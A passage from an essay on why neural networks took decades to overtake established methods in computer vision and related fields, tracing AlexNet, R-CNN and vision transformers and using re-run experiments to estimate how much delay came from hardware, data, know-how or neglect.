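A convolutional network has no separate, hand-designed stage. Its first layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the picture, and at each position it multiplies the pixels by the weights and adds up the results. For example, a filter three pixels square, with −1 down its left column, 0 down the middle and 1 down the right, gives zero on an area of uniform brightness. On a vertical edge where brightness rises from 10 to 90 from left to right, it gives 3 × (90 − 10) = 240. The next layer applies filters to the first layer's outputs, so it can respond to combinations of edges. Some layers keep only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, which makes the result less sensitive to the object's exact position.

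A convolutional layer applies each filter across the whole picture, so it needs few weights. AlexNet's first layer has 96 filters, each covering 11 by 11 pixels in three colours, or 34,848 weights in total. A single neuron connected to every pixel of the same picture would need 150,528.

Backpropagation sets the filter weights, and some of the resulting filters resemble hand-designed features. Girshick and colleagues note that first-layer filters in such networks capture edges at different angles and contrasts between colours. The designers of SIFT and HOG had therefore chosen reasonable first measurements, but their systems mostly lacked the later layers. In the network that Girshick and colleagues examined, one unit in the last convolutional layer responded mainly to people, another to text, and another to shiny reflections.

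### Digit readers and cheques

The layered design came from studies of the visual cortex in animals. Kunihiko Fukushima had built a network like this, the neocognitron, but he had no way to train all of it from labelled examples, and LeCun supplied a method for doing so.

LeCun told Tom Mitchell on *Machine Learning*, a podcast about the field's history, that he first tried convolutional networks in Toronto in 1988, on shapes he had drawn with his mouse. That October he moved to Bell Labs, where he got a powerful computer and several thousand handwritten digits from American postcodes. Within two months, he says, his network had beaten every earlier result on the digits. He published this network in 1989, and Karpathy re-created it more than thirty years later.

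In the mid-1990s, banks began using machines based on this work to read cheques. By 2001 these machines were reading an estimated 20 million cheques a day, about a tenth of all cheques in the United States. Convolutional networks had thus occupied a commercial niche of the kind Levinthal describes for more than a decade before they won the main vision contest.

The method developed little further in this niche, partly for reasons unrelated to its merits. In LeCun's account, AT&T broke itself up in 1996 and separated the researchers from the engineers who sold their work. The two patents on convolutional networks went to NCR, a subsidiary that made the machines, where he says nobody knew what a convolutional network was. LeCun then spent about five years compressing scanned documents and returned to neural networks only in 2002. He celebrated when the patents expired in 2007. It is hard to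 know whether they stopped anyone else, but with so few specialists, losing one of the most productive for six years must have mattered.

Machine learning researchers had meanwhile turned to support vector machines, which some of LeCun's colleagues at Bell Labs had helped to invent. LeCun thinks they won because their theory was easier, which he considers a bad reason to drop a method that performed well. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, the 2012 AlexNet paper, reprinted in 2017 with a new prologue, gives another reason. Networks with many layers were very difficult to train in the 1980s, and researchers wrongly concluded that starting from random weights was hopeless, when the networks needed far more labelled data and computation. If that is right, someone with a few thousand pictures in 2000 could reasonably have chosen a support vector machine, even though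 the general conclusion about deep networks was mistaken.

Vision researchers did keep using convolutional networks for some tasks. Girshick and colleagues mention about two decades of work that used them to find faces and pedestrians, typically with only two convolutional layers.

### Resistance from reviewers

In the best-known story of resistance, LeCun's group submitted a paper in 2011 to the 2012 meeting of CVPR, the leading computer vision conference. The paper described a network that labelled every pixel of a photograph with the kind of object it belonged to. LeCun told Mitchell that the network matched or beat the best published results and ran fifty times faster than its nearest rival. All three reviews were very negative. As LeCun remembers it, the reviewers mostly did not know what a convolutional network was, did not believe that an unfamiliar method could work so well, and asked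 why anyone would learn features that could be designed. He wrote to the program chair that machine learning researchers had no reason to submit to a conference where nobody could understand their work. ICML, a leading machine learning conference, then accepted the paper.

Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton give a slightly different account in their prologue, writing that the conference rejected the paper because it used neural networks and so gave no insight into how to design a vision system. That objection is more principled than not knowing the method, and it fits a field whose members saw designing features as the scientific part of their work. But the rejected paper was LeCun's own, and Hinton was his postdoctoral supervisor and long-standing ally, so neither account is a neutral record of what the reviewers wrote.

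The conference programme is better evidence, and it contradicts part of LeCun's account. He told Mitchell that in 2012 nobody could get a neural network paper into CVPR, but that year's conference published *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification*, by Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber. The paper used networks that learned their own features to recognise handwritten digits and traffic signs. One paper cannot show that neural network work was as easy to publish there as work using other methods.

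Most attention that year went elsewhere. *CVPR 2012 Highlights from Andrej Karpathy* describes one paper that made a HOG detector extremely fast by computing the features at a single scale, and another that sped up deformable part models by building all their part templates from a few basic ones. Both papers were useful, but only to people who kept using HOG.

Some researchers had avoided neural networks on advice, without studying them. One who had worked with the older methods recalled in *CVPR Daily*, a conference newsletter from RSIP Vision, being told as a new doctoral student that neural networks did not work and were best left alone. The student followed the advice and so knew very little about them when they arrived in 2012 like "a major tsunami". This is only one person's memory, but it agrees with the accounts of researchers who backed neural networks. It shows how an opinion that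 may have been fair in the 1990s could last until 2012 without anyone testing it again.

### The contests of 2011 and 2012

A 2011 contest on recognising German traffic signs used more than 50,000 pictures in 43 categories. In *Multi-column deep neural network for traffic sign classification*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues report that their entry won the final phase with 99.46% of signs correct and was the only one to do better than people. They trained several convolutional networks on GPUs, each on a differently processed version of the pictures, and combined their answers. In *Traffic sign recognition with multi-scale convolutional networks*, LeCun (2011) describes a similar system that came second in the first phase with 98.97%.

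These results appeared at a neural network conference, and vision researchers could easily dismiss results on traffic signs. Signs are flat, follow standard designs and come in only a few dozen kinds, whereas a dog may be lying down, half hidden or one of a hundred breeds. It was reasonable to ask for results on ordinary photographs, which Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton provided in 2012.

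These are the entries that Russakovsky and colleagues list for the 2012 ImageNet contest:

| Team | Main method | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| University of Toronto (AlexNet) | Convolutional network | 16.4% |
| ISI, University of Tokyo | Fisher vectors, linear classifiers | 26.2% |
| VGG, University of Oxford | SIFT, Fisher vectors, linear support vector machine | 27.0% |
| Xerox Research Centre Europe | Fisher vectors | 27.1% |
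| University of Amsterdam | SIFT-based features | 29.6% |
| LEAR, INRIA Grenoble, with Xerox | Hand-designed features | 34.5% |

Without extra training pictures, AlexNet's error was 16.4%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. That is 37% fewer errors, somewhat less than the "almost halved" of the 2017 prologue. The 15.3% given in many accounts is for a version that also trained on extra ImageNet pictures, which the runner-up did not use.

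The best score from hand-designed features had also stopped improving. The winning error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 25.8% in 2011, when the Xerox group won, but neither Xerox nor any other group using hand-designed features matched that in 2012. The organisers had changed some of the categories, so the scores for 2011 and 2012 are not strictly comparable, but the leading hand-designed systems show no sign of further progress. Groups further back were still catching up, and the Tokyo team cut its error from 36.0% to 26.2% between 2011 and 2012.

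### What ImageNet and GPUs contributed

AlexNet had 60 million weights, and even ImageNet was barely large enough to train them. A label that picks one of 1,000 categories carries about 10 bits of information, so 1.2 million labelled pictures supply about 12 million bits, or one for every five weights. A network with so little label information per weight can memorise the training pictures and fail on new ones. Krizhevsky and colleagues reduced this problem by using dropout and by training on randomly shifted and mirrored crops, which made 2,048 variants of each picture. They write that the network overfitted substantially if either measure was left out. Earlier collections had only tens of thousands of labelled pictures, so a network this large, trained on them, would have been unlikely to work on new pictures.

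GPUs made training AlexNet practical. It took five to six days on two gaming cards with 3 gigabytes of memory each. The network's dimensions imply about 700 million multiplications per picture, so about 90 passes through the training set required roughly 8 × 10^16 weight updates. The special-purpose hardware that the SPRACH speech researchers used in the late 1990s would have needed more than four years to do that many. Simpler neurons, which output zero if their total input is negative and otherwise pass it on unchanged, also made training several times faster.

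AlexNet used two graphics cards, but a version with half as many filters, trained on one card, had a top-5 error only 1.2 points higher. That version would still have beaten every hand-designed system by a wide margin, so a small group could have won the ImageNet competition with one ordinary graphics card.

Teams with hand-designed systems had the same 1.2 million pictures and could also use GPUs, as the Amsterdam team did to train part of its 2011 entry. These resources helped them much less, as one would expect if the advantage of neural networks depended on scale. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that all their experiments suggested their results could be improved with just faster GPUs and bigger datasets.

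How much of the delay in vision was avoidable therefore depends mainly on the dataset. The contest pictures were available from 2010, so a good team might have won one or two years sooner, although it would have needed a substitute for dropout, which was new in 2012. It is harder to say whether the field should have built ImageNet earlier. Fei-Fei Li, who began the project in 2006, told VentureBeat that "hardly anybody supported" it. Li and Krishna (2022) argue in *Searching for Computer Vision North Stars* that progress in object recognition came from researchers rallying around a critical problem, with ImageNet as their main example. If vision researchers had wanted such a collection in 2005, they could perhaps have had it a few years sooner.

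Researchers could hardly have had ImageNet in 1995. Its organisers took pictures from Flickr and search engines, and paid many people to label them through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Search engines did not exist in usable form before the late 1990s, and Flickr and Mechanical Turk date from the mid-2000s. So perhaps one to five of the 23 years were avoidable. The higher figure applies only if the missing dataset counts as the field's own fault.

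Vision researchers, not neural network specialists, built the ImageNet dataset. The community behind the established methods therefore created the test on which a neural network beat those methods, and it accepted the result.

### How fast the teams switched

The contest had six teams in 2012 and 24 in 2013, more than in the three previous years combined. Most of the 2013 teams used convolutional networks, as did almost all of the 36 teams in 2014. The table shows the winning scores and the scores of two groups that had used hand-designed features in 2012. The figures up to 2014 come from Russakovsky and colleagues and the later ones from *Introduction to Computer Vision*.

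| Year | Winner | Winning top-5 error | Errors removed since previous row | Oxford | Amsterdam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | 28.2% | – | – | – |
| 2011 | Xerox | 25.8% | 9% | – | 31.0% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% | 36% | 27.0% | 29.6% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | 29% | 15.2% | 14.3% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% | 43% | 7.3% | 12.1% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% | 47% | – | – |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% | 37% | – | – |

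Within a year, the Oxford group went from Fisher vectors to a convolutional network that beat AlexNet, and the next year it came second with networks of up to 19 layers. Amsterdam also beat AlexNet within a year, as did Andrew Howard, a consultant who entered alone in 2013 and scored 13.6%. Experience with SIFT evidently did not stop people from learning the new method quickly. Krizhevsky and colleagues had helped by publishing their GPU code, and free software such as Caffe soon made the method even easier to learn.

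Vision researchers were probably held back by the difficulty of finding out whether neural networks would work, since until 2012 nobody had shown them one that won on their kind of photograph. If retraining and new software had been the main obstacle, they would have needed longer than the twelve months they took to switch.

AlexNet cut the winning error rate by 36% in 2012, and the winners of 2014 and 2015 cut it by 43% and 47%. The 2012 result looks like the start of a much faster trend, in which a gain of that size was ordinary. This is consistent with AI Impacts' finding that the jump was worth less than ten years of earlier progress.

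ResNet was the first winner of the ImageNet classification contest to make fewer errors than a trained person. The organisers ended the contest after 2017 because there was little improvement left to measure.

For image classification, the first demonstration came in 1989, parity in 2012 and displacement in 2013. Parity would date to 2011 if traffic sign recognition counted, or to 1989 if handwritten digit recognition did. Both were narrower tests than the ones most vision researchers used, so 2012 is the better date for the field as a whole.

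### Object detection

Attendees at the workshop on the 2012 contest argued about whether AlexNet's result would carry over to object detection. The standard test for detection was PASCAL VOC, a set of photographs with 20 object categories. Its score, mean average precision, combines the share of a system's predicted boxes that are right with the share of real objects it finds, averaged over the categories. A box counts as right if the area it shares with the true box is at least half the area the two cover together.

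Scores on this test had nearly flattened. Girshick and colleagues write that progress was slow from 2010 to 2012, with small gains from combining systems and from minor changes to successful methods. Their own answer to the workshop's question was R-CNN, which appeared in late 2013 and at CVPR in 2014. It finds objects in four steps:

1. An existing program, selective search, proposes about 2,000 regions that might contain an object.
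2. R-CNN stretches or squeezes each region to a fixed size of 227 by 227 pixels.
3. A convolutional network of AlexNet's design turns each region into 4,096 numbers.
4. A linear support vector machine for each category scores the regions, and the program discards boxes that overlap a higher-scoring box too much.

| System | Mean average precision, PASCAL VOC 2010 |
|---|---|
| Deformable part model | 33.4% |
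| Amsterdam system (SIFT, visual words) | 35.1% |
| Regionlets | 39.7% |
| SegDPM (part models plus other components) | 40.4% |
| R-CNN | 50.2% |
| R-CNN with a step that corrects the boxes | 53.7% |

R-CNN scored 13 points higher than SegDPM, the best system at the time, and 20 points higher than the basic deformable part model. The Amsterdam system gives the cleanest comparison because it used the same region proposals as R-CNN. Replacing its classifier and swapping its 360,000 hand-designed features for 4,096 learned ones raised the score from 35.1% to 50.2%, without any correction of the bounding boxes.

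Like the first successful speech systems, R-CNN kept much of the established method, including the region proposals and the support vector machine, and changed mainly the features. This made it easy to adopt and made the reason for the improvement easy to see.

PASCAL had far too few pictures to train such a network from scratch, so Girshick and colleagues trained it on ImageNet first and then on the detection task, which added 8 points. ImageNet was not built for detection, but training on it first meant that detection did not need a million labelled pictures of its own.

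A convolutional network alone was not enough for good detection results. Girshick and colleagues cite a rival network from the same period that predicted box positions directly and scored only 30.5% on the 2007 version of the test, where R-CNN reached 58.5%. Several entrants in the 2013 ImageNet detection contest also used networks and did poorly. The winner, from Amsterdam, relied on hand-designed features and used a network only to adjust the scores. Some researchers' doubts in late 2012 that AlexNet would transfer to detection were reasonable, because the first attempts often failed.

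Neural nets displaced older methods in the ImageNet classification contest in 2013 and in object detection in 2014. Hinton told VentureBeat that by 2013 "pretty much all the computer vision research had switched to neural nets", but that date is too early for the field as a whole. CVPR gave its 2013 best paper award to a method for running 100,000 deformable part models on one machine. Five months later, R-CNN could handle 10,000 categories in about a minute per image, compared with five minutes for the award-winning method, and was far more accurate. The winning score in the ImageNet detection contest rose from 22.6% in 2013 to 43.9% in 2014. Russakovsky and colleagues estimate that larger training sets explain only a few points of that rise.

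### Vision transformers

The next change began in 2020, when a Google team applied an ordinary transformer to images. They cut each image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and fed the patches to the transformer like words in a sentence, so a 224 by 224 image became a sequence of 196 patches. When trained only on ImageNet's 1.3 million images, this vision transformer did a few points worse than a convolutional network of similar size. After training on about 300 million images from a private Google collection, it did slightly better than the best convolutional networks.

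The usual explanation is that convolution builds in two useful assumptions, that nearby pixels are related and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. A vision transformer has to learn most of this from examples. The assumptions help when there are few training images, but with hundreds of millions the more flexible transformer catches up. Koehn and Knowles found the same crossover in machine translation.

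Each architecture then caught up where it had been behind. In 2021, Facebook researchers trained competitive vision transformers on ImageNet alone by varying the pictures more heavily during training. In 2022, another Facebook group, working with Berkeley, applied the training methods developed for transformers to a standard ResNet from 2015 and raised its accuracy from 76.1% to 78.8% without changing its design. After they changed the design too, their convolutional network matched the leading vision transformers of similar size. Google DeepMind reported in 2023 that convolutional networks also kept up with vision transformers when given very large datasets and similar amounts of compute. A good part of the vision transformer's early lead therefore came from better tuning, which this time favoured the newer method.

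Vision transformers matched convolutional networks in 2020, the same year they were first demonstrated, but there is no clear date when they displaced them. By 2025 most of the largest vision models were transformers. One was Meta's DINOv3, which has about 7 billion weights, though Meta also released smaller convolutional versions for devices with little computing power. In 2026 the leading general models accept pictures as well as text, typically by converting patches of each picture into inputs that a transformer can process like words. Convolutional networks remain common where models need to be small and fast.

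Shared tools probably made the move from convolutional networks to transformers easier. Both learn by backpropagation, run on the same GPUs and use the same software, and researchers can train either on one set of images and adapt it to another task. A laboratory could try a vision transformer by replacing only the network, whereas a vision group adopting convolutional networks in 2012 had to replace its features, its software and sometimes its computers.

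But the transformer also had advantages that convolutional networks had lacked. It had already taken over translation and language modelling, so Google's researchers knew how to train large ones, had the hardware, and had reason to expect that more data would help. LeCun's networks had only a much smaller commercial use, reading cheques, and by the end of the 1990s few researchers still worked on them. A new method that already has money and experience behind it from another part of machine learning may be adopted quickly whether or not it shares tools with the established one. One smooth transition is not enough to tell whether shared tools or this backing made the difference.

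## Re-run experiments: how much of the delay was avoidable

The histories of speech, translation and vision each ended with a guess about how much sooner neural networks could have overtaken the established methods. Researchers can check these guesses by repeating an old experiment and changing one thing at a time. They keep the original data and about the original amount of computation, and add techniques discovered later. If the old system improves a lot, the old hardware could have done more and the missing ingredient was know-how. If it barely improves until they enlarge the network or the dataset, the limit was hardware or data.

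### The 1989 digit network, rebuilt

In 2022 Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at Tesla, re-ran a 1989 experiment in which LeCun's group trained a neural network to read handwritten digits. The network had 9,760 weights and needed about 64,000 multiplications per picture. The group trained it for three days on a Sun workstation, using 7,291 pictures of 16 by 16 pixels, and the trained network misread 5% of 2,007 test digits. Karpathy's laptop did the same training in 90 seconds.

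The original pictures are probably lost, so Karpathy shrank digits from a later collection, MNIST, to the same size. His copy made 82 mistakes on the test, compared with 102 in 1989, so it is only an approximate replica. He then made these changes, keeping each one as he added the next:

| Change | Passes through the training pictures | Mistakes on 2,007 test digits |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the 1989 network | 23 | 82 |
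| Outputs treated as probabilities, with a scoring rule to match | 23 | 87 |
| Adam, a newer method for adjusting the weights | 23 | 72 |
| Training pictures shifted by up to one pixel | 60 | 43 |
| Dropout, and the simpler neurons that AlexNet used | 80 | 32 |

The final version made 61% fewer mistakes on the same data. Training took nearly four times as long, so the 1989 workstation would have needed about 12 days instead of three.

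Shifting the pictures removed 29 mistakes, more than half of the total gain. LeCun's group already had the necessary mathematics, so the change required only the idea and more computer time. The first change shows why such ideas can be hard to find. It let the network classify every training digit correctly, but test mistakes rose from 82 to 87. That rise is small enough to be chance, but a researcher in 1989 who had to wait three days for each result might well have dropped the idea.

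More data also helped. When Karpathy trained the unchanged network on 50,000 digits, it made 54 mistakes, and 24 when he also added the later techniques. But he ran the unchanged network through the larger set 100 times, about 30 times as much training as in 1989, which would have taken the Sun workstation three months.

After that, Karpathy ran out of easy gains. Some later inventions mainly help much larger networks, and a tiny transformer he built did worse than the convolutional network. He concluded that a time traveller to 1989 would soon have been stuck without a bigger computer. AlexNet needed about 11,000 times as much calculation per picture as the 1989 network and processed about 640 times as many pictures during training. That is about 7 million times as much calculation in total, so training AlexNet on the 1989 workstation would have taken more than 50,000 years.

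Hinton's diagnosis is consistent with this arithmetic. In his 2015 lecture slides, *Introduction to Deep Learning & Deep Belief Nets*, he blamed the failures of 1986 on labelled datasets that were thousands of times too small, computers that were millions of times too slow, bad starting weights and the wrong type of neuron. Researchers with better know-how could have fixed the last two at any time.

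In *Nature of progress in deep learning*, a follow-up post, Karpathy asked what could have produced AlexNet ten years earlier and found no single answer. He wrote that LeCun would have recognised nearly everything about its design in 1989, so Karpathy gave most of the credit to the engineers who made chips faster, hard drives bigger and GPUs programmable.

### A 2003 language model with later know-how

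The digit network was too small to show how much know-how helps in a large system. Sun and Iyyer (2021), in *Revisiting Simple Neural Probabilistic Language Models*, ran a similar test on a neural language model that Yoshua Bengio and colleagues published in 2003, an ancestor of those translation researchers began using in 2006. The model predicts the next word from the previous few. It is usually scored by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words it is choosing between, so lower is better.

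| Model, tested on Wikipedia articles | Weights | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 design at about its original size | 32 million | 216 |
| 2003 design, enlarged | 221 million | 128 |
| 2003 design with 16 layers and later techniques | 148 million | 31.7 |
| Transformer | 148 million | 25.0 |

Perplexity is an exponential of the average error, so the fair way to compare models is by ratio. Measured this way, enlarging the 2003 model accounts for 24% of the gap between it and the transformer. Later know-how, including how to use many layers, accounts for 65%, and the transformer's design for the remaining 11%. These shares would change somewhat if Sun and Iyyer had added the ingredients in a different order. The transformer is still much better at predicting a passage's last word when it depends on something much earlier, with 30.6% correct compared with 0.4% for the updated 2003 model.

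Sun and Iyyer also removed techniques one at a time. The 16-layer model's perplexity was 660 without residual connections, which let signals skip past layers, and 418.5 with an older method of adjusting the weights. Both scores are far worse than the small 2003 model's. Someone in 2003 with an enormous computer and every later technique except one would have seen a large, deep network do worse than a small one, and reasonably concluded that depth doesn't help.

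The effects of know-how and hardware are hard to separate. The later techniques improved results more than size alone did, but many of them help only in a network that nobody could have trained in 2003. Sun and Iyyer's network took 32 hours to train on four powerful gaming GPUs.

### Speech networks without pre-training

Maas and colleagues studied which parts of the design and training mattered in the speech networks that had just displaced Gaussian mixtures. Pre-training had turned out to make almost no difference, so the new systems were much like the hybrids of the early 1990s, but deeper and with 10 to 100 times as many weights. Maas and colleagues attributed the slow progress of the earlier work to limited computing power and training data.

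They trained networks of different depths on 2,100 hours of telephone speech, keeping the number of weights at about 36 million:

| System | Word error rate, main test | Word error rate, second test |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixtures | 26.9% | 39.5% |
| Network with one hidden layer | 25.8% | 43.2% |
| Network with three hidden layers | 21.4% | 38.2% |
| Network with five hidden layers | 20.6% | 37.4% |

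Even with modern hardware and far more speech data than anyone had in the 1990s, a shallow network did slightly better on one test and worse on the other. Making it bigger did not help much. With 200 million weights and one hidden layer, its error on the main test was 24.3%, still worse than that of a three-layer network a sixth of the size.

Training computation depends mainly on the number of weights, so in the 1990s a three-layer network would have taken about as long to train as a one-layer network with equally many weights. The SPRACH hybrid of 1998 made about 55% more errors than IBM's system. Using three layers instead of one removed 17% of errors in the test by Maas and colleagues, and predicting senones removed 22% in Dahl's voice search experiments. If both gains had carried over in full, SPRACH would have made about as many errors as IBM's system (1.55 × 0.83 × 0.78 ≈ 1.0).

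They probably would not have carried over in full. SPRACH already modelled some of the context that senones capture, and its largest network had only about 2.5 million weights. Ellis and Morgan had also found in 1999 that the gains from enlarging such networks were shrinking. A tie is therefore close to the best result possible on 1998 hardware, and laboratories seldom rebuild a working system just to match its performance.

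Some of the missing know-how took very little effort to apply, though. Networks learn faster if each weight update carries over part of the previous one, and engineers choose how much. Most speech researchers used a setting of 0.9. When Maas and colleagues raised it to 0.99, the error rate on the main test fell from 22.8% to 20.6%, a reduction of about a tenth.

### What know-how is worth at different scales

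These experiments measured gains as reductions in error, which are hard to compare across fields. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured them in compute instead. If an old method needs ten times as much compute as a new one to reach the same result, the new one's gain is tenfold.

Most of the smaller changes to language models, such as new types of neuron, ways of marking word order and ways of adjusting the weights, each gave a gain of less than twofold. All the changes tested, including the step from the LSTM to the transformer, together gave a 7.9-fold gain on small models. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7-fold, so many of the improvements overlap.

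An earlier estimate, based on published results, had put the total gain from better algorithms between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold. To explain the difference, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of increasing size. They measured loss, the average error in predicting the next piece of text, and subtracted the part that they think no model can remove. The harder the target, the more compute the LSTM needed relative to the transformer:

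| Comparison | Gain | How they got it |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer over LSTM, easy target (loss 3.4 above the minimum) | 7.9-fold | Training runs |
| Transformer over LSTM, harder target (2.5 above the minimum) | 29-fold | Training runs |
| Transformer over LSTM, at compute levels of 2017 | about 77-fold | Probably the fitted curves, since their largest transformer had only 29 million weights |
| Early transformer over LSTM, at compute levels of 2023 | 352-fold | Extrapolated |
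| All innovations, at compute levels of 2023 | 3,360-fold | Extrapolated, partly from other researchers' estimates |

The transformer's advantage therefore depends on scale, as the crossing-curves model assumes, while the other changes since 2017 gave about the same gain at every size Gundlach and colleagues tested. The extrapolated figures are sensitive to small errors in the slopes. They may also underestimate the LSTM, because researchers have spent years learning how to enlarge transformers and very little time doing the same for LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that a thorough search for good LSTM settings could narrow the gap. Sennrich and Zhang's re-tuned translation systems show how much such a search can change a comparison.

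Their small-scale result gives a rough idea of how many years of hardware progress know-how could have replaced. They put Moore's law, the steady improvement of chips, at 32-fold per decade. At that rate, a tenfold gain equals six to seven years of chip improvement. Compute for notable models has since grown 4.1-fold a year, so the same gain now equals less than two years of growth. The techniques come from language modelling in the 2010s, so this is only a guide to what a speech group could have gained in 1998.

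Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, asked which innovations need large amounts of compute. They trained language models of two sizes, with about 50 million and 110 million weights, and measured the compute each technique saved as a ratio. A ratio below 1 means the technique wasted compute.

| Technique | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation (keeps each layer's signals in a steady range) | 1.84 | 1.42 |
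| Rotary embeddings (mark the order of the words) | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Multi-query attention (shares some calculations to save memory) | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention (compares each word with only some earlier ones) | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The first two techniques helped immediately. A small group with old computers could have discovered techniques like these, so their absence in the 1990s may count as neglect. The last two did harm in the smaller model and made little net difference in the larger one. Sanderson and colleagues class them as innovations that need scale, along with the transformer, whose gain they estimate at 20- to 50-fold from published translation results. But they stopped training after 50,000 steps, about a twelfth of a full run, and neither technique produced a net gain. Their view that these techniques help in larger models rests on other people's results.

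A group that tried sparse attention only on a small model would have had good reason to reject it. Similarly, a re-run on a small budget can show that an idea would have worked, but a failure may only mean that the experiment was too small.

### Dates and an estimate

Hardware limits also depend on money. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Distributed Training Interactive Simulator* estimates how large a model someone could have trained in three months with an unlimited budget on the GTX 580, the graphics card used for AlexNet. The simulation gave 10^26 operations, enough for a model the size of GPT-4, using 16 million cards at a total price of about $5 billion. Some inputs, such as network delays, are guesses. Nobody would have spent that much on an unproven method, and nobody knew how to train such a model. The estimate below therefore keeps laboratories' spending near its actual level.

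The table covers the years from first demonstration to parity. It separately lists the time the field then took to switch, since some of that time is unavoidable. When two things were missing, it attributes the delay to whichever arrived last. "Missing know-how" means years when the hardware and data were good enough but even a well-funded effort would still have been looking for the right techniques. "Neglect" means years that a larger effort would have saved.

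| | Speech recognition | Machine translation | Image classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| First demonstration | 1989 | 1997 | 1989 |
| Parity | 2009 | 2015 | 2012 |
| Displacement | 2014 | 2017 | 2013 |
| **Years from first demonstration to parity** | **20** | **18** | **23** |
| Waiting for hardware | 10–18 | 10–13 | 18–20 |
| Waiting for data | 0 | 0 | 1–3 |
| Missing know-how | 1–5 | 3–6 | 0–1 |
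| Neglect | 1–8 | 1–4 | 1–2 |
| **Years from parity to displacement** | **5** | **2** | **1** |

These ranges are judgements based on the re-runs and the case histories, and nobody has measured them directly.

For speech, the shorter estimate of the wait for hardware assumes that a deeper network predicting senones could have matched the best Gaussian systems around 1999. The longer estimate assumes that the field needed GPUs. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* dates the announcement of CUDA, the software that opened Nvidia's GPUs to uses other than graphics, to 2006, so 2007 is a reasonable start. Deep networks beat Gaussian systems with as little as 24 hours of speech, so data was not the obstacle.

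The translation network that Sutskever and colleagues trained in 2014 was far beyond the hardware of the 1990s. Eight GTX 580 cards, on sale from late 2010, could have trained it in a few weeks, and a smaller network might have been enough a few years earlier. Large parallel texts for the main European languages existed by then. Most of the remaining delay looks like missing know-how, because attention, word pieces and back-translation all entered neural translation between 2014 and 2016. The rest was neglect, because few people with GPUs were working on translation.

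Vision had the longest wait, mostly for suitable GPUs, which arrived between 2007 and 2009. If the late dataset also counts as the field's own fault, the delay due to neglect rises to as much as five years.

At the midpoint of each range, neglect accounts for about a fifth of the delay in speech, a seventh in translation and less than a tenth in vision. Hardware accounts for at least half in every field. Researchers who left neural networks in the 1980s often blamed a lack of compute. In the collection *A Scrapbook of Neural Network Lores*, Peter Norvig, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, recalls quickly giving them up for that reason.

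### The problem of hindsight

The weakest part of the estimate is how it separates delay caused by missing know-how from delay caused by neglect. A re-run trains the old network with techniques discovered later, so it shows what was possible. But a larger effort at the time would have had to find those techniques first, without knowing which of many ideas would work.

*Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise*, by the pseudonymous essayist gwern, describes the delay as a Catch-22. With the right techniques, researchers could have produced impressive results on supercomputers years earlier, and those results would have justified the cost. But they could find the techniques only through many failed runs on the same machines, so they didn't develop the know-how until one cheap GPU was enough for all the failures. If researchers had known the techniques from the start, gwern argues, everyone would have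 seen steady progress from the 1980s instead of a sudden revival.

Much of what is labelled missing know-how in the table was a further effect of slow hardware, which limited how many experiments a group could run. At the training times Dahl and colleagues reported, a group with one machine could try about 90 ideas a year with a GPU, or four without.

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated the compute used in the original paper behind each of 36 innovations found in two leading open language models. The experiments that introduced byte pair encoding to translation took about 9 × 10^18 operations, and those for the transformer about 4 × 10^19. On the hardware that SPRACH used in the late 1990s, these would have taken roughly 90 years and 400 years. One GTX 580 could have done them in about two months and ten months at full speed,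 or perhaps three times as long in practice. So these experiments were out of reach in 1998, but a small laboratory could have run them by 2011.

Barnett counts only published experiments, so the real totals, including failures, were higher. He also points out that researchers with less compute might have used it more carefully.

Gwern goes too far in claiming that neural networks could not have succeeded decades sooner and that the field was never short of ideas. That is convincing for the 1970s, when no computer could have trained a useful network. It is less convincing for the years just before each switch, when a few of the missing pieces were already familiar and easy to test. Using senones as a network's outputs, for example, took one experiment. Fifty groups working on neural networks would probably have tried it sooner than five.

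Vision researchers turned to neural networks in large numbers after 2012, so we can partly measure how much faster a larger effort finds techniques. According to Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, better algorithms for image classification were worth a doubling of compute every nine months, with a wide uncertainty range of four to 25 months. At nine months per doubling, five years of full attention would be worth a hundredfold increase in compute, and at 25 months only about fivefold. Compute was also growing quickly in those years, and Gundlach and colleagues suspect that this growth drove much of the apparent progress in algorithms. A field with as many people but the computers of 2003 would have learned more slowly.

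Re-runs can also understate what was possible. Karpathy modified the 1989 network using techniques that researchers had mostly developed for much larger ones. If many people had spent the 1990s working on networks with a few thousand weights, they might have found methods that suit small networks. Nobody has had much reason to look for such methods since.

A better test would repeat the search without knowing what worked. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) describes similar experiments. Teams of six AI agents receive a question and an experimental set-up from a published paper, but not its findings, and the experimenters check how many the agents recover. One could give such agents the speech data and computing budget of 1998, ask them to beat a Gaussian system, and repeat the test with larger teams to see how much sooner they succeed. But current models were trained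 on thirty years of papers about what worked. A fair test would need a model trained only on text from before 1998, and there may not be enough of it to train a capable one.

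## Publication records and interviews: how researchers and conferences responded

Re-running an old experiment can show that a neglected method would have worked. To learn why so few people were working on it and what other researchers did once it succeeded, we need records of what they published and accounts of how they chose their methods.

### How benchmarks opened the field and then narrowed it

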